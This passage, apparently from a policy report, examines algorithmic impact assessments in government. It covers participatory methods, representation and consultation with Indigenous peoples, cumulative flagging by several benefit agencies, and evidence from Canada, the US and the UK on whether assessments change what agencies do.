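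### Time, jargon and fear

Officials attend meetings as part of their jobs, while claimants may lose wages or have to pay for childcare. Arnstein describes residents who went to three to five meetings a week, most of them unaware that they could reclaim babysitting and travel costs. One woman complained that surveys took up the time she needed for her washing and didn't change anything.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, a guide for city staff, recommends gift cards for participants, a fee for community organisations, childcare, snacks and trained interpreters. A benefits agency would also have to make sure the payments did not reduce anyone's benefits. These costs continue as long as the agency wants people's help, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that many participatory projects depend on sustained pay, training and translation.

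Technical language can silence people who do attend. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, Black representatives asked why a plan put four playgrounds in the white half of a neighbourhood and two in the Black half. An official gave a long explanation about land costs that most of them did not understand, and they approved the plan. Observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer plan. Residents with their own paid adviser might have learned this at the time.

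People can challenge a model without understanding it. In trials of its method in San José, San Francisco and South Africa, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* found that participants without technical expertise could question a system's purpose and foresee its consequences. In South Africa, participants warned that a service for survivors of gender-based violence might retraumatise the survivors, a risk that a technical audit would have missed.

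Fear is harder to remedy. *Security at the Border?* (2026) studies refugees and asylum seekers in the UK, where one interviewee described a "presumption of guilt" in border control. People who have to prove to an agency that they are telling the truth have good reason not to criticise its technology in front of its staff. Benefit claimants may worry that a complaint will lead to an inspection. An independent organisation could recruit participants, meet them without officials present and pass on their comments anonymously. But officials then could not ask participants questions, and in a small village they might still guess who had spoken.

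### Who speaks for the group?

A 1968 study by the US housing department found that most city agencies in its Model Cities programme were not working with representative groups. According to Arnstein, the people involved tended to be upwardly mobile workers, and their agreement was little evidence of what unemployed, young or very poor residents thought.

Every way of choosing representatives leaves someone out. Kaminski and Malgieri compare police advisory boards in Phoenix, which represent 12 demographic groups, with those in San Francisco, which represent districts. A disabled migrant woman in Phoenix might belong to several of the groups and be a minority in each. In San Francisco, she might be the only person like her in her district.

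The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe has proposed choosing participants through a process like jury selection, which would prevent officials from picking people they expect to agree with them. But random selection often misses small groups. If 1% of claimants are deaf migrants, a random panel of 30 has only a 26% chance of including even one. An agency could draw most of the panel at random, reserve some places for people at particular risk and interview others separately. One deaf migrant still cannot speak for all the others, so organisations that send a representative should have to report back to their members and bring the members' answers to the next meeting.

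### No duty to act on the answers

Community boards that advise US police on technology usually have few resources and no power to bind the police, so Kaminski and Malgieri question whether the boards' participation is more than a performance. European data protection law requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned during a data protection impact assessment, but only "where appropriate", and official guidance suggests that a survey may be enough. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* finds no binding duty in the AI Act to involve affected people beyond informing them. Canada awards points for consultation without requiring it, and Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise.

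An agency may also be willing to act but unable to. One practitioner interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) described a "power imbalance" in which deployers must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but may have little ability to change a system built by a stronger provider. An agency could reduce this problem with a contract that gives it the right to require changes or cancel.

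A modest remedy would be to require the agency to publish each objection with a reasoned answer. Kaminski and Malgieri go further and propose a collective right for affected groups to contest a system, which could change or end its use. A claimants' association could then challenge the scoring system as a whole, instead of each household having to appeal alone.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's method

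The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a method for companies and researchers who want to use medical images from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to develop AI. The NHS would run a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public from under-represented groups, chosen with attention to age, gender, region, ethnicity and socio-economic background. The procedure has seven steps:

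1. The applicants spend three to five hours discussing the best and worst outcomes of their project, whom it could harm and how to prevent this, and write down their answers.
2. A data access committee filters out applications that are incomplete, hard to understand or likely to put patients or clinicians at severe risk.
3. Eight to 12 panel members question the applicants at a workshop and look for harms they have missed. Two independent experts help them, and an NHS note-taker writes an account that the panel members check.
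4. The applicants revise their assessment.
5. The committee, which includes patient representatives, reads the revised assessment and the panel's account, then decides whether to release the images.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment.
7. The applicants update it as the project develops.

The panel reaches only the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, but its advice goes directly to a committee that can refuse the data. Applicants therefore have a reason to respond, and cannot hide criticism by leaving it out of their own report. The applicants' staff attend the workshop, so a benefits agency copying the method would need to change that part. Otherwise, claimants would be speaking in front of people who could stop their payments.

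The institute interviewed NHS staff, experts on impact assessment and possible applicants while designing the method. It had planned for applicants to run their own workshops, but the interviews showed that small companies lacked the money and skills. Applicants might also have played down the panel's concerns. The institute therefore made the NHS AI Lab responsible for running the workshops, although it said a body independent of the NHS would be preferable.

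No panel had tried the procedure when the institute published it, and the imaging platform did not yet exist. The institute accepts that a workshop cannot guarantee any change to a design. The procedure may also be hard to scale. If 12 teams applied in one quarter and ten people attended each workshop, each member of a 30-person panel would have to attend four workshops. The NHS's *Governing the use of data for AI* announces a trial with national imaging data, including chest scans of Covid-19 patients, but gives no results.

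### Data & Society's toolkit and the San José pilot

Data & Society published its toolkit in May 2026 with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, after 18 months of trials. It is meant for city staff without a large technical team:

1. Staff list the groups the system is likely to affect and contact organisations that work with them.
2. Each group attends a 90-minute introduction to AI, with slides available in English and Spanish.
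3. In another session, staff present the proposed system for about ten minutes and the group discusses it for an hour.
4. Staff analyse the hopes, expectations and concerns that people raised.
5. They write a report, which Data & Society recommends publishing and sharing with the participants.

The toolkit advises staff to start while they are still defining the problem, though they can also use it during a pilot or after launch. It does not measure the changes a system causes, so an agency would still need a bias test.

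One of the trials took place in San José, California, where the city council told staff in July 2023 to test whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. A city vehicle drove around one district filming the streets, and companies used the images to train software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents and vehicles people were living in.

*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents in Data & Society's discussions about the pilot feared the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents. The participants mainly worked for immigrant rights, while the city itself contacted organisations for homeless people, so these sessions are weaker evidence of what people living in vehicles thought.

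In 2024, before the assessment was complete, the *Guardian* reported on the pilot. After a public outcry, the city dropped its aim of detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety instead. Young and Kneese think the article did more to force the change than the assessment did. But residents had raised road safety as a priority in their discussions, so the assessment may have influenced the city's new focus. We cannot tell from the pilot whether officials would have changed their plans without the press coverage, or whether homeless people were better off afterwards.

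Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials, publish early findings, and hold some sessions in public and private ones for the people most at risk. They also suggest working with journalists, but an agency may be less willing to give access to assessors who brief the press.

### PaFRIA

PaFRIA is a participatory version of the FRIA. Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing PaFRIA*, developed it in three steps:

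1. They drafted a process based on the duties in Article 27.
2. They revised it over several rounds with deployers, affected end-users and experts, whose discussions revealed six clusters of tensions.
3. They turned those tensions into design principles and used them to produce the final process.

In a FRIA of the city's housing benefit score, affected people could contribute most to the parts on specific harms and complaints. Officials may know the time limit for an appeal, for example, but not that claimants need three weeks to get a document from a landlord.

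The revisions changed the process itself. They do not show whether an agency using PaFRIA would alter or abandon a real system, or whether claimants would be better off. Ullstein and colleagues wrote PaFRIA for the original deadline of August 2026, so the postponement to December 2027 gives agencies time to try it.

### Consultation with Indigenous peoples

An Indigenous people can hold rights collectively, so an agency cannot obtain its consent by surveying individual members. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on governments to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization requires the countries that have ratified it, including Brazil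 and Colombia, to consult in good faith with the aim of reaching agreement or consent.

In Canada, the Supreme Court held in *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004) that governments must consult when a decision might harm Indigenous rights, even if the people claiming those rights have not yet proved them in court. The duty grows with the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm, and governments may have to change their plans. But it does not give claimants a veto over land use while their claim is unproven. An algorithm that helps decide where to permit mining or logging could affect such rights, while one that only schedules office appointments probably would not.

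Data can also concern a community as a whole. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles, which assert their right to own, control, access and possess data about their communities. If 300 of a nation's 400 members let a benefits agency use their records, a model trained on those records could label the whole community as high risk, including the 100 who refused.

A dispute in Arizona shows the difference between individual and collective consent. Members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for research they understood to be about diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 and return the remaining samples. Better individual consent forms might have prevented the misuse, but they would not have given the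 tribe a say in research about its history.

An agency should therefore ask a nation how it makes such decisions before designing a system, and pay for the nation's own advisers. An agreement could then settle who stores the data, who may use them and what happens if the nation withdraws. The agency also has to consider who may be missing from the nation's official institutions. Until 1985, for example, Canadian law took Indian status from First Nations women who married men without it, which excluded many of them and their children from their communities.

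### Can participation legitimise a decision already made?

Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Claimants who test an agency's website for uploading documents do useful work for the agency. If the agency then says it designed its fraud score "with claimants", it presents their work as approval of a score they never discussed.

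The criticism applies to well-meant projects too. *Security at the Border?* argues that improving border technology with migrants' help may strengthen the system that harms them. ECNL insists that a fundamental rights impact assessment must inform the decision to use a system, not justify it afterwards. One practical check is whether the agency could still have refused the system without unacceptable losses when it first met the people affected.

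Consultation without power can still improve a plan, as one of Arnstein's examples shows. Planners in Denver thought that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit services instead. These planners had misunderstood the problem and were willing to learn, but a city that wants to save money by checking claimants more may understand their objections and still ignore them. Claimants then need the power to delay or refuse the system. *The urban right to AI* argues for enforceable rights in place of optional engagement.

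### Can organised minorities gain too much influence?

The opposite worry is that a small, well-organised group could override a government that everyone elected. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US social scientist and later a senator, argued that city councils already represent their communities. Claimants also have a personal interest in weaker checks, while taxpayers and people waiting for help may have nobody to represent them at the meeting. In Arnstein's time, opponents of community control argued that it would be costly, inefficient and would fragment public services.

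Participation can also favour people who are already influential. In a 2019 study of planning meetings in Massachusetts, Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick found that older people, men and homeowners were more likely to speak, and that speakers opposed new housing far more often than the general public did. An open meeting about a benefits score might attract more landlords than tenants.

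Arnstein answers Moynihan with an example from the political adviser Adam Walinsky. Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York, had 450,000 residents, about as many as Cincinnati. It had received no urban renewal money for more than a decade and got its first member of Congress in 1968 only after a lawsuit. A city-wide election can leave such a district in a permanent minority. Elected councils may also know little about a system. Amsterdam's council learned of the welfare model about a year after the Participation Council had advised against it.

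This is a strong argument for giving affected people a formal voice, but a weaker one for giving them the final decision. As a compromise, a panel of claimants and other residents could suspend the housing benefit score for six months, and the elected council could overrule the panel only by a public vote with written reasons. The existing checks would continue during the suspension and may also be biased, so the council would need figures on both the score and the checks before it voted.

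## Why is structural inequality hard to record?

Structural inequality is hard to record because many institutions and past decisions produce it together, while an AIA usually covers one system. An agency can complete an accurate assessment and still miss much of the disadvantage its clients face. The argument has four premises:

1. Assessors compare a system with current practice, which may already be unequal.
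2. They study one system, although a household may face many.
3. They count effects they can measure, which may differ from the harms people suffer.
4. They propose changes to the system, although the agency may have chosen the wrong problem to solve.

These premises describe common practice, but there are exceptions, such as the Dutch FRAIA method, which includes the question of whether an algorithm is necessary. Fairness tests fit the description more closely. Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that such tests examine isolated decision points, so they cannot show what causes some injustices or how to end them. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes a related criticism, that fixing only the algorithm can hide the unjust arrangements around it.

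*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on AI testing, explains the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that structural inequality can arise from people following accepted rules with no wish to harm anyone. Suppose a landlord asks for proof of a job, an employer wants a fixed address and a benefits office sends its letters by post. Each practice is reasonable, but together they can keep someone homeless. Another philosopher, Maeve McKeown, replies that homelessness is avoidable because some institutions have the power to prevent it. An assessor who finds nobody at fault should therefore still ask who could change the rules.

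### An unequal starting point

Canada's immigration department attributed the differences between nationalities in its work-permit analysis to agreements and admission rules, "not to the model itself". This is probably true, because the department's tool copies checks that officers already made. For example, every applicant from Hong Kong needs a special letter to obtain a police certificate, and officers would have to issue it even without the tool.

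But the analysis does not examine whether those rules are fair. There may be good reasons for some of them, such as protecting public health. The police certificate rules date from when another department ran the programme, and they also apply to countries that join now. A review might justify all the rules, but without one, nobody assesses the disadvantage.

The tool can also change how much a rule burdens people. Suppose all applicants used to wait eight weeks, and routine cases now take two weeks while the rest take seven. Everyone waits less, as IRCC expects, but there is now a five-week gap between the two groups. IRCC decides how to use the time the tool saves, so it could reduce the gap by moving officers to the slower applications.

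The result also depends on whom the assessor compares. South Korean applicants are at no disadvantage compared only with others who need a medical examination, but they have a much lower chance of the fast route if the comparison covers everyone who eventually gets a permit. Officers had approved most of the applications that the tool would have sent to the slower route, 81% of those from 2019 and 87% of those from 2022.

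Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that researchers must always define "equally qualified". Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. Black and white workers with the same education had the same chance of a transfer, so comparing them would have shown no disparity. But many Black workers who could do the job had no diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools.

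The three economists call this systemic discrimination, meaning that unfair decisions elsewhere create the difference. To measure it, they asked real hiring managers to rate three sets of CVs:

- The first set had typically white names.
- The second had typically Black names and the same range of work experience.
- The third had typically Black names and the weaker experience that Black applicants would have after the hiring discrimination found in an earlier study.

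The managers rated the first two sets almost equally but rated the third about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the first, even though they knew why the experience differed. A test that changes only a name, or only a person's sex, as in the study of London care records, would miss almost all of this disadvantage. Bohren and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper reports a field experiment in which racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring.

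### Checks from several agencies

Suppose six agencies each flag 5% of the households they deal with. If the flags are independent, a household known to all six has a 26.5% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁶), compared with 5% for a household known to only one.

Suppose poor households deal with all six agencies and richer ones with only one. If every agency flags its poor and rich clients at the same 5% rate, six separate assessments will show no difference by income. Yet the poor households are more than five times as likely to receive at least one flag.

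Independence means that a flag from one agency does not change the chance of a flag from another. This is a strong assumption, because agencies often share data or look for the same signs. The table compares it with two alternatives. In the partly related case, a fifth of households have irregular incomes, and each agency flags 17% of these and 2% of the rest, which is still 5% of all households.

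| How the six agencies' flags relate | At least one flag | Three or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| Partly related | 22.6% | 1.3% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

The agencies issue 300 flags per 1,000 households in every row. As their flags become more alike, more households receive none and the rest receive more each. An assessor who reported only the first column might think shared data had helped. In the partly related case, a household with an irregular income has a 67% chance of at least one flag.

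In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose a measure of this concentration. They divide the share of people who get a bad result from every system by the share expected if the results were independent. For example, if two agencies each flag 5% of households independently, 0.25% of households would be flagged by both. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio is eight.

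In experiments on three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often than systems that did not. Building systems on the same general-purpose AI model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. The experiments used older models, so agencies would have to measure the effect in their own systems.

According to La Quadrature du Net's *Fight against algorithmic social control*, France's public health insurer tried a score for low-income beneficiaries in 2010, the unemployment agency began experiments with fraud detection in 2014, and the pension fund has used a sorting algorithm since 2016. The unemployment agency told the group, however, that it was not using algorithms to check people's job searches. The family benefits score rises with low income and unemployment. If other agencies use similar factors, they will tend to flag the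 same households, but nobody has published figures that would show how often this happens.

The same problem can arise within one agency, where assessing models one by one could make a substantial combined burden look trivial. Denmark's benefits authority uses up to 60 models to detect possible fraud, according to Scottish Legal News' *Denmark*. If 60 models each independently flagged one claimant in a thousand, 5.8% of claimants would receive at least one flag. Amnesty International UK's *Denmark* warns that the authority's tools risk discriminating against disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes.

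Shared systems also affect access to jobs. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same CV-screening service. An applicant the service repeatedly marks down could lose many opportunities at once, which the paper calls a bottleneck.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this fear is exaggerated. If 90 employers each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are. It may also make discrimination easier to find, because investigators have only one ranking to examine.

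Hedden and Raghavan's argument works best where people compete for a fixed number of places, as in hiring or public housing. A candidate who takes one job leaves the others open to other candidates, but a household that has been inspected once can still be inspected five more times. The number of households that escape benefit checks depends heavily on how similar the agencies' flags are. Their point about finding discrimination still applies if the agencies let outsiders examine the shared system.

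### Who decides what counts as an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that the people who carry out and oversee an assessment construct the impacts it records. In an environmental assessment, for example, experts estimate how much a project will add to the pollutants in a river. The harms from this pollution include illness, inedible crops and the loss of a clean place to swim. The pollutant level is real, but the experts chose it to stand in for these harms because officials can measure it and act on it.

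The choice of what to measure can end up depending on what an agency already records. Metcalf and colleagues describe a child welfare model in Allegheny County that predicted whether someone would report a child again and whether the county would place the child in foster care. Neither is the same as harm to a child, since a child may be in danger without being reported, and hostile neighbours may report a family many times. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studied the system, argued that defining maltreatment by these outcomes was its greatest source of racial bias. An assessor who checked the predictions against the same records would repeat the mistake of treating reports and placements as harm.

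The impacts an assessment records can differ greatly from the harms people suffer. In a 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, consultants listed effects on rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis, in which about 650,000 Rohingya people had fled to Bangladesh. Facebook is a private company, but a benefits agency could make the same kind of mistake by reporting "delayed payments" and leaving out evictions.

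Assessors also have trouble knowing when an assessment is complete, because they can judge this only if they already know what harms exist, and they rely on the assessment to find those harms. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think the regress ends only when technical experts, affected communities and an outside body with power to demand changes agree on what the assessment must cover.

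They also reject a list of impacts set by a regulator alone, because regulators know too little about people's lives. But without a compulsory list, an agency can leave out harms it would rather not measure. A regulator could set a minimum list and require agencies to add harms that claimants report. Even then, some structural harms would be hard to include, because they build up over many decisions that each add only a little. For example, an agency may count each of six document requests as a minor inconvenience, even though a claimant who answers all six loses several days' pay.

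### Fraud or unclaimed benefits?

Officials choose which problem to solve before anyone builds a model. A benefits agency can look for people who receive too much or for people who receive too little. CNAF's score looks for overpayments, while Hans de Zwart suggested that Amsterdam look for people missing out on welfare. The consequences of each kind of result are very different:

| Result | Search for overpayments | Search for unclaimed benefits |
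|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | The household repays money | The household receives money it is owed |
| False positive | An honest household faces a check | A household gets an unnecessary letter or makes a failed claim |
| Missed case | The agency loses money, and the household may build up a debt | The household goes without |

Suppose an agency overpays 5,000 households by €600 each, a total of €3 million, while another 4,000 households fail to claim €1,500 each, a total of €6 million. If the agency builds a fraud model, its bias test will compare error rates between groups of people who receive benefits. Those rates could be equal, but the test would still leave out the €6 million in unclaimed benefits.

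Agencies have an incentive to look for fraud rather than unclaimed benefits, since recovering overpayments saves money and new claims cost money. They also have legitimate reasons to check payments. Early checks can save people from large debts, and the public may be less willing to fund benefits if it thinks cheating is common.

An agency searching for unclaimed benefits may have no records of people who have never claimed. It might therefore need tax or housing data, and some people would object to the intrusion. The model could also overlook migrants or casual workers whose records are incomplete. An assessment should compare the two projects without assuming that the more generous one is fair.

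### Can one agency assess a whole society?

Defenders of narrow assessments reasonably reply that a benefits agency does not control schools, rents or immigration agreements, and may have no data on them. If officials have to describe how their system relates to structural inequality, many will write only that it "may affect vulnerable groups". Others can check the answer to a narrow question, such as how many lone parents the system wrongly flags. Broad assessments could also delay a useful system because of problems it did not cause.

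Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that elected legislatures decide how much to spend on benefits and whom to tax, and officials should not remake those decisions through an assessment form. Bohren and colleagues' results partly support this view. Telling managers about past discrimination did little to change their ratings, and the economists conclude that systemic discrimination may need system-wide policies. Only a government or legislature can adopt most of these.

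The reply is persuasive about who should carry out reform, but it does not justify leaving out the evidence. Legislators cannot fix a rule if they don't know what it does, and the agency that applies the rule often has the best figures. IRCC could have listed each rule that sends all applicants from a country to manual review, along with the number of people it affects and the body that can change it. That would not have required a theory of Canadian society. It could then have sent the list to the ministers responsible for the agreements.

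*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* predicts that it will be difficult at first to get organisations to consider social effects early, because they want to avoid liability or protect profits. But it argues that the documents they produce can help governments make better policy later, even if organisations comply imperfectly.

### Practical additions

An agency could first compare the proposed algorithm with not using one. Environmental assessors already make this kind of comparison. In 2014, Anadarko Petroleum applied to build dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Its consultants compared the plan with a smaller project and with no construction at all, according to Data & Society. The federal land agency still issued a permit after letting the public comment.

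For a benefits score, the alternatives could include random checks, caseworkers' own choices, and spending the money on clearer forms. Data & Society warn that predicting what would happen without a project always involves some guesswork, which makes it harder to argue against a project that promises definite benefits. Trying the score in only some offices would replace some of that guesswork with evidence. Removing an algorithm does not remove harm, since Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too.

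Cumulative assessment would count the checks a household receives from all agencies. Bohren and colleagues cite related work within one service, a study of how racial discrimination passes through successive stages of Michigan's child welfare system. Environmental impact statements can also cover how fairly earlier environmental harms were distributed among local communities.

Linking flags across agencies would be riskier, because agencies could use a file of every suspicion about a household to carry out more checks. A national statistics office could hold the linked data and publish only group totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for student grants. A survey would be cheaper and safer. Asking 2,000 households how many official checks they had faced in two years could show whether a few households face most of the checks, though people might forget some checks or never learn that an algorithm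 had selected them.

Spending comparisons would show what else the agency could do with the money. In 2016, Menlo Park, California, hired consultants to estimate the city's costs and revenues with and without a proposed development, including the effects on police and schools. This made very different effects comparable, but only as changes to the city's budget. A benefits agency that used the same method would count every successful new claim as a loss. It should report money that reaches entitled people separately from its own savings.

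Area-level monitoring would track each district over several years. An agency or statistics office could publish the number of checks, suspended payments and successful appeals per 1,000 households, alongside police stops and the distance to the nearest public office. The Markup did part of this from outside when it mapped crime predictions in 38 places, but it covered only one company's software. District figures can show that several systems are putting pressure on the same place, so officials can use them to decide where to start asking residents what has changed. The figures cannot prove that an algorithm caused a change, because something else, such as a factory closure, may have happened in the same year.

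## Do assessments change what governments do?

Assessments have changed some government systems, but most published figures are counts of completed forms or public records, not of changes. The best-documented reversals usually followed a lawsuit, a press investigation or bad results once the system was in use.

An assessment has an effect if a government does something it would not otherwise have done. An agency that uses a benefits score might abandon it, drop a variable that penalises lone parents, or start checking randomly chosen households to measure errors. A household might also use the published assessment to overturn a demand for repayment.

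A completed form does not show that the assessment changed the system. The agency may have planned to drop a variable anyway, or an official may describe a finished design and change nothing. Canada's procedure makes it hard to tell whether an assessment had an effect, because departments have to publish only the second of their two completed questionnaires. If the first questionnaire led a team to add a route of appeal, the public would see that the system has one but not that the assessment prompted it.

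### Canada's assessments and its AI Register

Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that in the early days of Canada's Directive, the portal had received only one AIA, from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, from spring 2024, put the total at 18, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August.

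Departments have kept publishing AIAs. The Government of Canada portal added one on study permit extensions in November 2025, and Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) records another from March 2026, on a virtual assistant for staff who handle public servants' pay. That makes at least 24 by late 2026, and the true number is probably higher. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing from June, cites the government's AI Register as its transparency measure and does not give the number of AIAs.

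The Register, launched in November 2025, lists far more systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. Government employees were the intended users of 86.3% of the systems. The institutions were developing 44% of the systems and using 39%.

Most of the 409 systems probably need no AIA, so dividing 24 by 409, which gives 6%, does not show what share of the required assessments departments have done. Many of the systems translate documents, summarise text or answer employees' questions instead of helping to decide people's cases. Others are exempt or have not launched yet.

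A tool for staff can still affect the public. Canada's border agency uses one called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other registered system, yet Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers interpret the flags. About 88 of the 409 registered systems use personal information, and these would be a better place to look for missing assessments than the Register as a whole.

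Das and colleagues found few completed AIAs among the entries. They also cite a separate Western University register of automated tools in Canadian government, in which only 4% of 303 tools had a public assessment. Neither finding measures compliance, because neither separates the tools that need an AIA from those that don't.

The Register's entries rarely cover staff training or human review, and many describe error-prone tasks without mentioning any limitations. Chinook, which immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name, despite public criticism of it. A department may not classify a tool as AI if it mainly sorts and displays applications. The Register also leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).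 The government calls the Register an early version for gathering feedback, so later versions may fill some of these gaps.

In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests that entries link to AIAs where they exist. A compulsory field explaining why a system has no AIA would be even more useful, because a department would have to claim its exemption publicly.

### American and British records

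US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Such totals depend heavily on how agencies report. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in its use of AI, mainly because it began to include research projects.

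Agencies labelled 12% of the uses, or about 430, as high-impact, which means they need an impact assessment. Agencies decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are. Many agencies reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it is hard to judge whether AI is the principal basis when a system informs a person's decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

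Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop using high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes their progress as of that month.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
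| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for two other uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system; had not met all requirements for its one remaining high-impact use |
| NASA | Said safeguards were in place; had not completed an independent review |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

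The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs and the State Department come closest to documented effects of assessments, although the agencies may have had other reasons for them. Relabelling a system changes the agency's duties without changing the system itself. It may be correct for general office software, but it is also an easy way to avoid an assessment. The missing update from Homeland Security, which had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, concerns more intrusive uses. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database.

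Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish a description of each tool it covers. Departments met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools they had identified by March 2025, 125 in total, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The target excluded public bodies associated with departments, although some of them also publish records. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 records from 73 bodies.

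*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) describes a record for a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. A garage owner can learn from the record that the tool exists, but a record is not an impact assessment. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, though greater trust would be a poor sign of success if the tools worked badly.

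Australia made AI transparency statements compulsory for many federal bodies in February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### How a form shapes what people notice

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested whether people think differently after completing an assessment, which counts of assessments don't show. Their participants were 38 university students taking an AI ethics course. In teams of three or four, each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative.

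During an 80-minute online class, each team worked through one of three impact assessment forms, from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. Half of the teams assessed a realistic video chatbot for general use, and half assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

Afterwards, half of the students chose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent for their product. Their new concerns often matched the form they had used. Five students added stereotyping, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which raises it. Several who had used the US form worried about children, whom only that form mentions. Students with the Canadian form wrote about audit trails, which its questionnaire covers at length. More students also proposed remedies instead of only naming problems.

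The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Every team used a form, so some of that increase may have come from the hour of discussion itself. Discussion alone is less likely to explain the differences between forms, although these are based on a handful of answers. Johnson and Heidari did not test for statistical significance, and they warn that students lack practitioners' experience. If officials respond similarly, a government that wants them to consider rural claimants should name rural claimants in a question.

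*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) involved people closer to practice, who expected to use their template to guide design as well as to comply with rules before launch. This is encouraging, but their expectations are weaker evidence than an actual change to a design would be.

### What leads governments to cancel systems

In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues examined 61 public systems that governments had cancelled or paused. The causes included lawsuits, critical journalism, protest by civil society groups and officials' doubts about whether a system worked, and several often applied to the same system.

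Cases in Britain and the Netherlands fit this account. The UK Home Office used a tool that gave visa applicants of certain nationalities higher risk scores. When campaigners sued, the department argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but it stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the court could hear the case. The lawsuit achieved its main aim, but the public never learned exactly how the algorithm worked. In the Netherlands, the education agency halted its risk-based checks after journalists reported on them, a court ended SyRI, and Amsterdam's own evaluation led it to drop Smart Check.

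Researchers can study only the cancellations they hear about, and these are not a random sample. Suppose journalists investigate 20 government systems, and governments cancel ten of them. Governments also cancel ten other systems after internal reviews, but researchers learn of only two of these. They would find that journalism preceded ten of the 12 known cancellations, or 83%, when it preceded only half of all cancellations. Because they study only cancelled systems, they would also miss the ten that survived a press investigation, so they could not say how often such investigations lead to cancellation.

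Assessments probably look less effective than they are. An assessment works best if it stops a bad system before anyone builds it, but then there is nothing to cancel and often no public record.

### Self-assessment and its incentives

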